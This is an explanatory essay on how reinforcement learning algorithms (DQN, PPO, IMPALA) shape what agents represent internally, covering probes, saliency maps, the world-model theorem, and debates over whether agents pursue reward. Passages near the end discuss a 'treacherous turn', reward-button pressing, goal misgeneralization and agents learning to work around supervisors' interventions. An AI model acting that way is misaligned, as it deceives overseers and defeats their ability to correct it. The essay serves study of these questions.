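# How the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm affects what agents learn internally

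## Reinforcement learning algorithms and the ways to look inside a trained agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. In deep RL, the agent is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. The RL algorithm is the rule that determines those changes from the agent's experience and rewards. Researchers usually compare algorithms by how many points the agent scores and how much practice it needs to do so.

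We can't tell from equal scores how each network solves a task. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, one with an algorithm called DQN and the other with one called PPO, on a simulated copy of a labyrinth that neuroscientists use to study mice. The route to the goal has six two-way choices. Both networks received the same pictures of the maze from above and had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They differed only in their final outputs, which the two algorithms require to be different. Both learned to solve the maze consistently, and an observer would have a hard time telling the agents apart by watching them walk to the goal.

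Do the layers the two networks have in common encode the maze in the same way? More broadly, does the choice of algorithm affect what an agent represents, whether it plans, and what it pursues after its environment changes? The answer matters for AI safety because researchers who study an agent's internals have usually trained it with one algorithm, and the systems people worry about may be trained with another.

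### What there is to learn

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

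$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. Their difference, $A = Q - V$, is the advantage of the action. If a junction has a value of 5 and turning left there has an action value of 6, turning left has an advantage of +1.

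An agent can learn to predict how much reward is coming, learn directly which action to take, or do both. Much of the difference between algorithms is in which of these they train the agent to do.

### Three update rules

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learns to predict. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it to play Atari video games from the raw screen. The network has one output per action, its estimate of that action's value, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN reduces the squared violation of that condition,

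$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\theta^-$ for an earlier copy of them, which stays fixed during the update. The quantity inside the square is the temporal-difference error, the gap between one prediction and a slightly better informed one a step later.

Each update thus corrects the network's predicted return for an action, based on how much too high or too low the prediction was. The loss does not directly favour good actions, but the agent will behave well if its predictions rank the actions correctly.

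DQN stores the agent's experience in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in the Atari experiments, and each update uses a random sample of 32 stored steps. Most of that experience comes from older versions of the agent, so DQN is an off-policy method. To explore, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, which Mnih and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

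PPO, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the policy itself. Its ancestor is the plain policy gradient, which raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its estimated advantage $\hat{A}$. That works for one small step, but repeated steps on the same batch of experience can push the policy much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore wrote the objective in terms of a ratio, $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$, the probability of the action now over its probability when the agent collected the batch, and clipped it:

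$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

(This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to DQN's exploration rate.) With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was, further increases do not raise the objective. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so if an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the gradient that would move it back remains. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

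PPO needs advantages, and to estimate them it trains a value function alongside the policy. It is therefore an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses and the critic predicts. When actor and critic share layers, the full objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\,(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2 + c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t),$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. So the network receives one signal of the form "more of this action here, less of that one", and a second that corrects a forecast, as in DQN, though a forecast for the state and not for each action. PPO makes several passes over each batch and then collects a new one with the updated policy, which is why people class it as on-policy. The formula is still current: *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this same clipped objective and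 learned value function.

The IMPALA algorithm is an actor-critic method for training at scale. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, had many machines play and send their experience to a central learner. By the time an experience arrives, the learner's policy $\pi$ may be several updates ahead of the policy $\mu$ that produced it. Their correction, V-trace, computes a target for the value function:

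$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \gamma^{k-t} \left(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1} c_i\right) w_k \left(r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\right).$$

Here $w_k$ and $c_i$ are both the ratio $\pi/\mu$ for the action taken, each capped at a ceiling. The formula starts from the current estimate and adds the temporal-difference errors along the rest of the trajectory, shrinking each one if the current policy is less likely than the old policy to take the actions involved. An action that the old policy took with probability 0.5 and the current policy would take with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2. Espeholt and colleagues set both ceilings to 1, so no weight exceeds 1. The ceiling on $w$ determines which value function the learning converges to (that of a policy somewhere between $\mu$ and $\pi$), while the ceiling on $c$ affects only the speed of convergence.

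The critic then moves towards $v_t$, and the actor moves in the direction

$$w_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\left(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t)\right),$$

with an entropy bonus on top.

### Why PPO and IMPALA belong together and DQN does not

The actor's update in IMPALA multiplies a probability ratio, the gradient of a log-probability, and an advantage estimate. PPO's gradient has the same three factors where clipping is inactive. The two algorithms treat old data differently. PPO drops a sample once its ratio has passed the clipping limit in the direction that improves the objective, whereas IMPALA keeps the sample and caps its weight. The usual form of PPO also has no equivalent of IMPALA's V-trace correction to the value target.

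Without staleness, even these differences disappear. All the ratios become 1, and the V-trace target becomes the ordinary sum of the next $n$ rewards plus the estimated value of the state after them. The resulting update is that of advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older and simpler method. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding reduction for PPO. With a single pass over each batch, the policy has not yet changed, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is the same as A2C's. The researchers then matched the remaining settings (optimizer, learning rate, five steps per batch, no normalisation of advantages and a few more) and trained both on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. After 3,000 steps the two programs had produced exactly the same model. Huang and colleagues did not run IMPALA, but the step from A2C to IMPALA follows from the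 formulas above.

The methods are related but not interchangeable in practice. Espeholt and colleagues drew half of each batch from a replay buffer, which made the data considerably older. On one navigation task, an agent with V-trace then averaged 250.8, while an agent with no correction averaged 85.0.

No comparable change of settings turns the DQN loss above into either of the others, because the DQN loss contains no action probability or advantage. DQN also has no policy apart from its value estimates. Textbooks divide the field accordingly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers DQN and its value-based successors in one part and PPO in another, on policy gradients and actor-critic methods. How closely two algorithms are related affects how much we can learn by comparing them. If A2C and PPO agents turn out alike inside, that is weak evidence that algorithms in general don't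 matter, since, as Huang and colleagues point out, the comparison is between two sets of hyperparameters for PPO.

### Channels from the algorithm to the network

An algorithm touches a network only through the weight changes it produces, but several separate features of the algorithm feed into those changes.

The most obvious difference between the algorithms is what the network is trained to output. A network that outputs action values must distinguish a state close to the reward from one far away, even if both have the same best action, but a network that outputs only action probabilities can treat them alike. PPO and IMPALA combine the two, because they train a critic to predict values alongside the policy.

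The algorithm also affects which data the agent trains on. Mnih and colleagues describe a feedback loop in on-policy learning. If the best action is currently to move left, the next training samples come mostly from the left-hand side, and if the best action switches to moving right, the samples come mostly from the right. Experience replay smooths out these shifts by averaging over many past policies. Changing the data without changing the loss can change results. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that DQN scored higher on 41 of 49 Atari games when it prioritized certain experiences for replay than when it sampled them uniformly. These scores don't show what the networks learned internally.

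DQN and PPO differ in both their learning target and their training data, so comparing only these two algorithms cannot show whether the target or the data caused a difference between their networks. Halvagal and colleagues therefore added a third algorithm, Deep SARSA(n), which learns values like DQN but only from the current policy's experience, like PPO. The target is the better explanation for a difference if Deep SARSA(n)'s networks resemble DQN's, and the data are the better explanation if they resemble PPO's.

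Exploration also affects the training data, because it determines which states the agent visits. A DQN agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. PPO and IMPALA agents sample from their own policy, so they often try actions they rate nearly as good as the best and rarely try ones they rate as terrible. The entropy bonus that keeps this sampling varied is a term in the loss, so it also affects the weights directly.

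When the actor and critic share layers, the coefficient $c_1$ also affects what those layers learn, because it sets the weight of the value error relative to the actor's loss. Halvagal and colleagues think the actor's signal overwhelmed the critic's in their PPO agent, which would explain why its encoding was organised around actions. In Schulman and colleagues' robotics experiments, $c_1$ had no role because the actor and critic had separate networks.

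The last channel is regularisation, used loosely here to mean anything that restrains the updates. PPO's clipping is part of the algorithm's definition, but other restraints, such as limits on the size of the gradient or the normalisation of advantages, are added by convention. For DQN, Mnih and colleagues clipped positive rewards to +1 and negative rewards to −1, and noted that their agent then could not tell large rewards from small ones. Software defaults also differ. A2C uses the RMSProp optimizer and five steps per batch by default, while PPO uses the Adam optimizer and 128 steps for Atari or 2,048 for simulated robots. Two agents trained with different algorithms may therefore differ in half a dozen ways that are not apparent from the algorithms' names. It is more useful to compare training recipes, meaning the algorithm together with the architecture, hyperparameters, data collection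 and task.

### The two meanings of "IMPALA"

The name "IMPALA" often confuses readers because it can refer to an algorithm or a network. Espeholt and colleagues introduced the algorithm and, in the same paper, tested it with a small network of two convolutional layers and a deep network of 15 convolutional layers with residual connections, which let a signal skip some of the layers. The deep network became popular in its own right and took on the algorithm's name. The original paper already treated the algorithm and network as separable. Espeholt and colleagues also trained the deep network with A3C, an older actor-critic method, and found that the deep network beat the shallow one "irrespective of the reinforcement learning algorithm used".

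"IMPALA" names both a training algorithm and a network architecture, and many "IMPALA" agents in interpretability research have only the architecture. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar levels of a game. Their table of hyperparameters gives the architecture as "Impala", but they trained the agents with PPO and left out the recurrent part of the original network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of those agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, and they call groups of its layers "IMPALA blocks". Researchers have also used the IMPALA algorithm to train the DRC, a recurrent network of quite different design. Using the terms "IMPALA algorithm" and "IMPALA network" makes it harder to mistake an agent trained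 with PPO for evidence about the IMPALA algorithm.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some concept, such as whether there is a wall to the agent's left. If $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer, the probe estimates the probability of the concept as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. High accuracy on fresh examples means the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form, but not necessarily that the network uses it. Even an untrained network passes on a good deal of its input, so a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of the same probe on a randomly initialised network or on the raw input. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the concept in a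 form that no linear classifier can read.

To test whether a network uses some information, researchers intervene on its activations and observe how its behaviour changes. Mini and colleagues did this with an agent that runs through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They picked 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer that seemed to track the cheese's position, and replaced their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is causal evidence that these channels affect the agent's actions by representing the cheese's position, and the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

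Interventions also have limits. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing the channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues had not found. An intervention with no effect doesn't prove that a representation is unused, because a duplicate elsewhere in the network may compensate. Edited activations can also be unlike any the network produces by itself, in which case its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

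Neither probes nor interventions make it easy to compare two whole networks, because a given unit in one has no counterpart in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing how each network relates states to one another. The researcher shows a network $n$ states and computes how similar its activations are for every pair, typically as the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors. This produces an $n \times n$ table that can be compared with tables from other networks, whatever their architecture. The researcher can also average the entries over chosen pairs to test whether the network encodes states similarly when they share a best action or when they play the same role in the structure of the maze.

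The result depends on which states and pairs the researcher picks, and groupings can overlap. In the maze of Halvagal and colleagues, most pairs of states that play the same structural role also share the same best action, so a network that groups states by one will also appear to group them partly by the other. Like probing, the method shows what a network encodes but not whether its behaviour depends on that encoding. It also needs a baseline, because two runs of one algorithm from different seeds, the random starting points of training, will not match exactly. Only a difference larger than the one between such runs can be attributed to the algorithm.

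Saliency maps are the most popular tool and the most troublesome. A saliency map is a heat map over the agent's input that highlights the parts that most influence the output. Some methods compute it from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, others blur or mask parts of the image and record how the output changes, and layer-wise relevance propagation traces the output backwards through the network. It is easy for people to look at the map and make up a story about what the agent is thinking.

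Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to support claims about agents. Among 90 papers, they found 46 such claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of behaviour, and only three, or 7%, came with any further experiment. They then tested some interpretations themselves. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the map lights up around a tunnel through the wall, and a well-known interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and tunnel sideways, the saliency did not reliably follow. It weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Altering the displayed score lowered the agent's reward by varying amounts while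 the maps stayed much the same, and the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from only 0.041 to 0.274.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them. Their case studies covered two games and agents trained with A2C, an algorithm they say they chose arbitrarily, so the results show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong but don't measure how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues interpreted their own maps with appropriate caution. They inferred that a wall at the end of the level appeared to matter more to the critic than the coin did, but acknowledged that the coin might still matter somewhat.

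The flaws of a saliency method matter somewhat less when it is used to compare algorithms. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency that falls on each game object and compare the totals across agents trained with A2C, PPO, DQN and a variant of DQN. If a saliency method is biased towards large or brightly coloured objects, showing every agent the same images limits how far that bias can distort the comparison. They also track the totals through training and repeat the main results with other saliency methods. They acknowledge that the totals alone cannot establish whether the policy relies on an object, so they also test the agents' behaviour, for example by changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout and measuring how well each agent still plays.

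## What theory predicts about whether the algorithm matters

There are good theoretical arguments both that the choice of algorithm matters little and that it matters a lot. Much of the conflict goes away once we separate what an agent does, and what it must know to do it, from how its network arranges that knowledge.

The argument that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter is clearest in tasks small enough for a table, where the agent stores a separate number for each action in each state instead of using a network. Q-learning, the tabular ancestor of DQN, converges to the optimal action values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Policy-gradient methods also reach an optimal policy if the gradients are exact and the starting states cover the whole task. A task has only one set of optimal action values, so algorithms that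 converge to an optimal policy earn the same amount of reward, though they may break ties between equally good actions differently.

This guarantee is for tables, which have no hidden layers, so it has no bearing on representation. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state, which is impossible in a large task. Once a network replaces the table, an algorithm like Q-learning may not converge at all. But there is a stronger argument that doesn't depend on convergence.

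### The world-model theorem

DQN, PPO and IMPALA are all "model-free", meaning that none includes a component that predicts the next state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned to predict its environment anyway. They define a world model as a bounded-error estimate $\hat{P}(s,a,s')$ of the transition probabilities, which is what a planner needs to simulate the future.

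They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the true state. There is no reward. The agent receives a goal as an input, and a goal is a sequence of subgoals to meet now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal offers a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability $q$, the agent must achieve it with probability at least $(1-\delta)q$, for every goal of depth up to $n$. Its policy then determines a world model with error

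$$\left|\hat{P}(s,a,s') - P(s,a,s')\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s,a,s')\,(1-P(s,a,s'))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ must encode the probability to within about 0.07.

The proof extracts the model by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time, and we want to learn this from the agent's behaviour alone. We give the agent a goal it can meet either by starting with action $a$ and then seeing the door open at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or by starting with action $b$ and then seeing it open more than $r$ times. The first action only shows which bet the agent has taken. At $r = 6$, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a good agent starts with $b$. At $r = 7$, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it starts with $a$. The switch comes at the median number of openings,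 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound includes $\delta$.

This argument does not depend on how the agent was trained. If a DQN-style agent and a PPO-style agent both meet its requirements, both must encode roughly the same facts about what actions lead to.

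Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from random behaviour. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest goal depth at which the agents performed well on average. So the result seems to hold for agents that perform well on average but fail at some goals, at least in an environment this small.

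The theorem has exceptions. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the agent in the example above could be off by almost 0.005, several times the true probability.

The original proof also assumes a deterministic policy. A DQN agent that always takes its highest-rated action meets this assumption, but a PPO agent that samples its actions does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to stochastic policies, but with a looser bound and the requirement that $\delta$ be below one half. Otherwise the argument fails, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a fair coin is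 always at least half as successful as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about what it knows.

Cifuentes also uses simpler goals. "At most $r$ openings in $n$ pushes" covers a huge number of sequences of outcomes, but for a deterministic agent two sequences are enough. We can offer it a choice between one opening and several failures in a row. If a door opens 30% of the time, three failures in a row (34%) are more likely than one opening, but four (24%) are less likely. From the agent's choices in those two cases, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

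A further result of Cifuentes suggests that this "world model" can be rather thin. Even if every state looks identical to the agent, the transition probabilities can still be inferred from the choices of a sufficiently good agent. The goals concern the true states and have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can act at random and do as well as any policy could. Only the first action reflects what it knows, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes, and might fail if delay were penalized. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but do not claim that the agent plans with it.

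A bigger obstacle to applying the theorem is that it requires many goals, while most of the agents whose internals researchers usually study learned one task with one reward. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, points to chess endgame databases, which play perfectly but contain only stored answers, without whatever model of chess was used to compute them. These databases show that perfect performance on a narrow task doesn't require a world model, though they aren't counterexamples to the theorem because each has only one goal. Branwen suspects that long enough training on such a task can even remove a world model from a network.

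The theorem therefore sets a minimum for what general agents must learn, whichever algorithm trains them, but it doesn't constrain how they represent it. A network that memorises the right move for each square can behave identically to one that computes the distance to the goal, and the betting procedure would extract the same probabilities from both.

### Three ways for two states to be the same

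The format might depend on the algorithm because the algorithm affects which situations a network can safely treat alike. Halvagal and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a grid of four squares. The agent starts at the bottom left ($s_1$), the other squares are bottom right ($s_2$), top left ($s_3$) and top right ($s_4$), and it can move up, down, left or right. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is. Suppose that reaching $s_4$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that everything else gives 0.

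The strictest notion of sameness is bisimulation. Two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if every action has the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities:

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a), \qquad P_C(s,a) = P_C(t,a),$$

for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of bisimilar states, where $P_C(s,a)$ is the total probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads into $C$. The squares $s_2$ and $s_3$ fail this test, even though each is one step from the goal. Going up from $s_2$ earns the reward, and going up from $s_3$ hits a wall. No other pair passes either, so bisimulation leaves all four states separate.

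MDP symmetry also allows us to relabel the actions. Call the relabelling $\sigma$, with one part for states and one for actions. It is a symmetry of the task if

$$P(s,a,s') = P(\sigma(s),\sigma(a),\sigma(s')), \qquad r(s,a) = r(\sigma(s),\sigma(a)).$$

Here $\sigma$ reflects the grid in the diagonal from start to goal. It swaps $s_2$ with $s_3$ and leaves $s_1$ and $s_4$ in place, and it swaps up with right and down with left. We can check the moves one at a time:

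- Up from $s_2$ reaches the goal and pays 1. Its mirror image, right from $s_3$, does the same.
- Left from $s_2$ leads back to $s_1$, as does down from $s_3$.
- Down or right from $s_2$ hits a wall, and so does left or up from $s_3$.
- Up from $s_1$ leads to $s_3$, and right from $s_1$ leads to $s_2$, which is the mirror image of $s_3$.

The sixteen combinations of state and action therefore form eight mirrored pairs. Merging each pair gives a smaller task with three states (start, one step away, goal), and any solution to the smaller task translates back into a solution to the original. This kind of reduction is called an MDP homomorphism.

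Under policy symmetry, two states are equivalent if the policy takes the same action in both, regardless of the task's structure. An optimal agent goes up from $s_2$ and right from $s_3$, so they are not equivalent. Both moves are equally good at $s_1$, so its grouping depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

| Kind of sameness | States grouped together | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | None | The same action has different effects |
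| MDP symmetry | $s_2$ and $s_3$ | Each is the mirror image of the other |
| Policy symmetry, if the agent first goes up | $s_1$ and $s_2$ | The agent goes up in both |
| Policy symmetry, if the agent first goes right | $s_1$ and $s_3$ | The agent goes right in both |

With a discount factor of 0.9, $s_1$ has a value of 0.9, and $s_2$ and $s_3$ each have a value of 1. A network that predicts only state values can treat $s_2$ and $s_3$ as one state but must distinguish them from $s_1$. A network that outputs only actions, and starts by going up, can treat $s_1$ and $s_2$ as one state but must distinguish them from $s_3$. The two training targets call for incompatible groupings even though the task and the behaviour are the same.

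This is the intuition behind the prediction that value-based methods encode MDP symmetry and policy-gradient methods encode policy symmetry. It is weaker than it looks, because DQN predicts a value for each action. Its correct outputs for up, down, left and right are (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9) at $s_2$ and (0.9, 0.81, 0.9, 1) at $s_3$. These are the same numbers in a different order, so the network has to distinguish the two squares at some point. By plain distance between the lists of outputs, $s_2$ is closer to $s_1$ than to $s_3$.

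The tendency towards MDP symmetry should be stronger in a larger maze, where action values far from the goal are all much lower than those near it and mirror-image states are equally far from the goal. PPO also complicates the comparison, because it trains a critic as well as an actor. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that no formal theory yet predicts which symmetries an algorithm will produce, and they test the idea by comparing DQN with PPO.

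### Different routes to the same values

Two algorithms with the same target can still affect a network differently, because their predictions move towards that target in different ways during training. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of learning the value function of a fixed policy. Monte Carlo learning moves the prediction towards the actual return once the return is known. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which DQN uses, moves the prediction towards the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state.

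In a table, both arrive at the same values. Under Monte Carlo learning, every part of the error shrinks at the same rate, $e^{-t}$. Under TD learning, the error splits into patterns that shrink at different rates,

$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the policy's transition matrix and measures how a pattern of values changes when the agent takes a step. A pattern that is constant across all states has $\lambda = 1$. A pattern that flips sign at every step has $\lambda = -1$.

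An agent moves back and forth between two rooms, earning 1 each time it leaves room A and 0 each time it leaves room B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true values of the rooms are about 50.25 and 49.75. If the estimates start at zero, after one unit of time Monte Carlo learning has learned 63% of both the average of the two values and the difference between them. TD learning has learned 86% of the difference but only 1% of the average. Each TD update compares a room's estimated value with that of the next room, so it corrects the difference quickly, but an error shared by both rooms almost cancels out.

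Lyle and colleagues argue that this order of learning hampers generalisation in a neural network. Early in training, the network has to fit sharp local contrasts before it has picked up the broad shape of the value function, and it learns to treat states separately. To measure this, they update the network on one state at a time and record in a matrix how its predictions change at all the others. The matrix has the highest possible rank for a lookup table, where each update changes only its own entry, and a low rank for a network that generalises broadly, where one update shifts many predictions together.

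DQN agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards became more like lookup tables, and ended up generalising less between states than a randomly initialised network. Agents trained without any reward stayed at low rank, as the theory predicts. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Lyle and colleagues compared PPO, whose actor and critic share a network, with a method that gives each its own network. The separate critic, which learned from TD errors alone, had the highest rank in every game early in training. This supports the claim that TD targets discourage generalisation, but the experiment compared parts of actor-critic agents. It did not swap DQN for PPO while holding everything else fixed.

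A follow-up experiment by Lyle and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the way a network learns a policy affects how well it generalises. They trained fresh networks to copy the policies of finished PPO agents, and in five games the copies did markedly better than the originals on unseen levels. The copies had stable targets and no TD errors. Either difference could explain the improvement, and both concern how the original networks learned rather than what they learned to do.

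### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

The arguments so far concern what an agent knows and how it encodes that knowledge, but people who worry about AI safety also want to know what goals a trained agent has. People often assume that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this assumption in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

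The argument starts from the policy gradient update, in which reward multiplies the change in weights. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and the network doesn't need to represent reward at all. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because thoughts about the button played no part in earning past rewards.

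Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Turner also points out that no real agent explores enough to meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. Those theorems require the agent to try everything, in which case it would eventually find and prefer the button if pressing it gave the most reward.

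In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. This excludes DQN, which picks the action with the highest predicted return. Such an agent does aim at reward in one sense, but its predictions come from past experience, and it would keep acting on them after the reward moved, until further training corrected them.

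Branwen objects that many other algorithms do optimise reward. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, simulates possible futures and chooses the move that leads to the best results. Turner accepts this for tree search itself but not for AlphaZero, the game-playing system that combines tree search with a neural network. The network evaluates the positions where the search stops, and Turner thinks it may have learned to favour things that merely coincided with winning, such as capturing pieces. Branwen replies that deeper search corrects such mistakes and that the network is only a cache for the search. As evidence, Branwen cites game programs that give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because only victory counts.

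Branwen is right about what happens as search becomes unlimited, and Turner is right that a real search stops early and inherits the network's errors. Their views are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Turner writes that the key factor is probably the share of computation that comes from search at run time. If so, the choice of algorithm matters a good deal.

Branwen's second objection is that a model-free algorithm can produce a network that itself runs a reward-seeking procedure. This is more troubling than the first for anyone hoping to infer an agent's aims from its training algorithm. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A simple network without memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the switch. A recurrent network trained the same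 way, but with its past rewards as input, pulls the wrong lever a few times after a switch and then changes over, even though its weights are frozen. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from the architecture, the inputs and the changing task.

The example shows that a policy gradient can produce an agent that tracks reward. It doesn't show that the agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is the task, and the set-up can't distinguish seeking reward from doing the task. Turner argued in the essay that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. He now accepts that this fails for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. What an agent learns therefore depends on the starting point of training as well as the algorithm.

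### Planners written in and planners learned

The lever example is also relevant to whether an agent can learn to plan when its algorithm contains no planner. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that it can. The post is about RL², in which a network trained by reinforcement learning comes to run a second learning process in its activations, as the recurrent network does with the levers. According to the post, RL training meets the conditions for RL² by default, and learned planning has probably already emerged in a weak sense.

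In a forum discussion of the post, one participant granted that some planning may arise this way but doubted that it would ever be dangerous. The participant expected powerful future systems to have a planner that people wrote into the algorithm, and expected systems without one to work too poorly to carry out, say, a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The participant called this a hunch and conceded the main point against it, that evolution has no planner but produced humans.

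Another participant leaned towards the opposite view, citing the "bitter lesson", the observation that general learning methods have tended to outperform hand-built ones in AI. A learned planner might therefore work better than a programmed one. The participant also suggested a middle position, in which designers strongly bias the network towards planning without forcing it to plan.

The world-model theorem can't settle this, because a policy can encode a model without using it to plan. Learned planning does exist, though. Researchers have found it in agents trained with the model-free IMPALA algorithm to play the puzzle game Sokoban. This case fits the middle position best, because no one programmed a planner, but the agents' network, the DRC, performs several internal steps before each action that it can use for planning.

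## Algorithms that respond differently to the same incentive

An agent can learn during training to work around its supervisors, even if it doesn't plan. Whether it learns this depends partly on how its algorithm accounts for a supervisor's interventions. The convergence guarantees for tabular algorithms assume that the environment always carries out the action the agent chose. When that holds, Q-learning, Sarsa (a close relative that learns from the next action the agent takes) and a direct search for the best policy are all meant to find the same optimal behaviour. If a person, a safety filter or a mechanical fault can substitute a different action, the three can produce very different behaviour.

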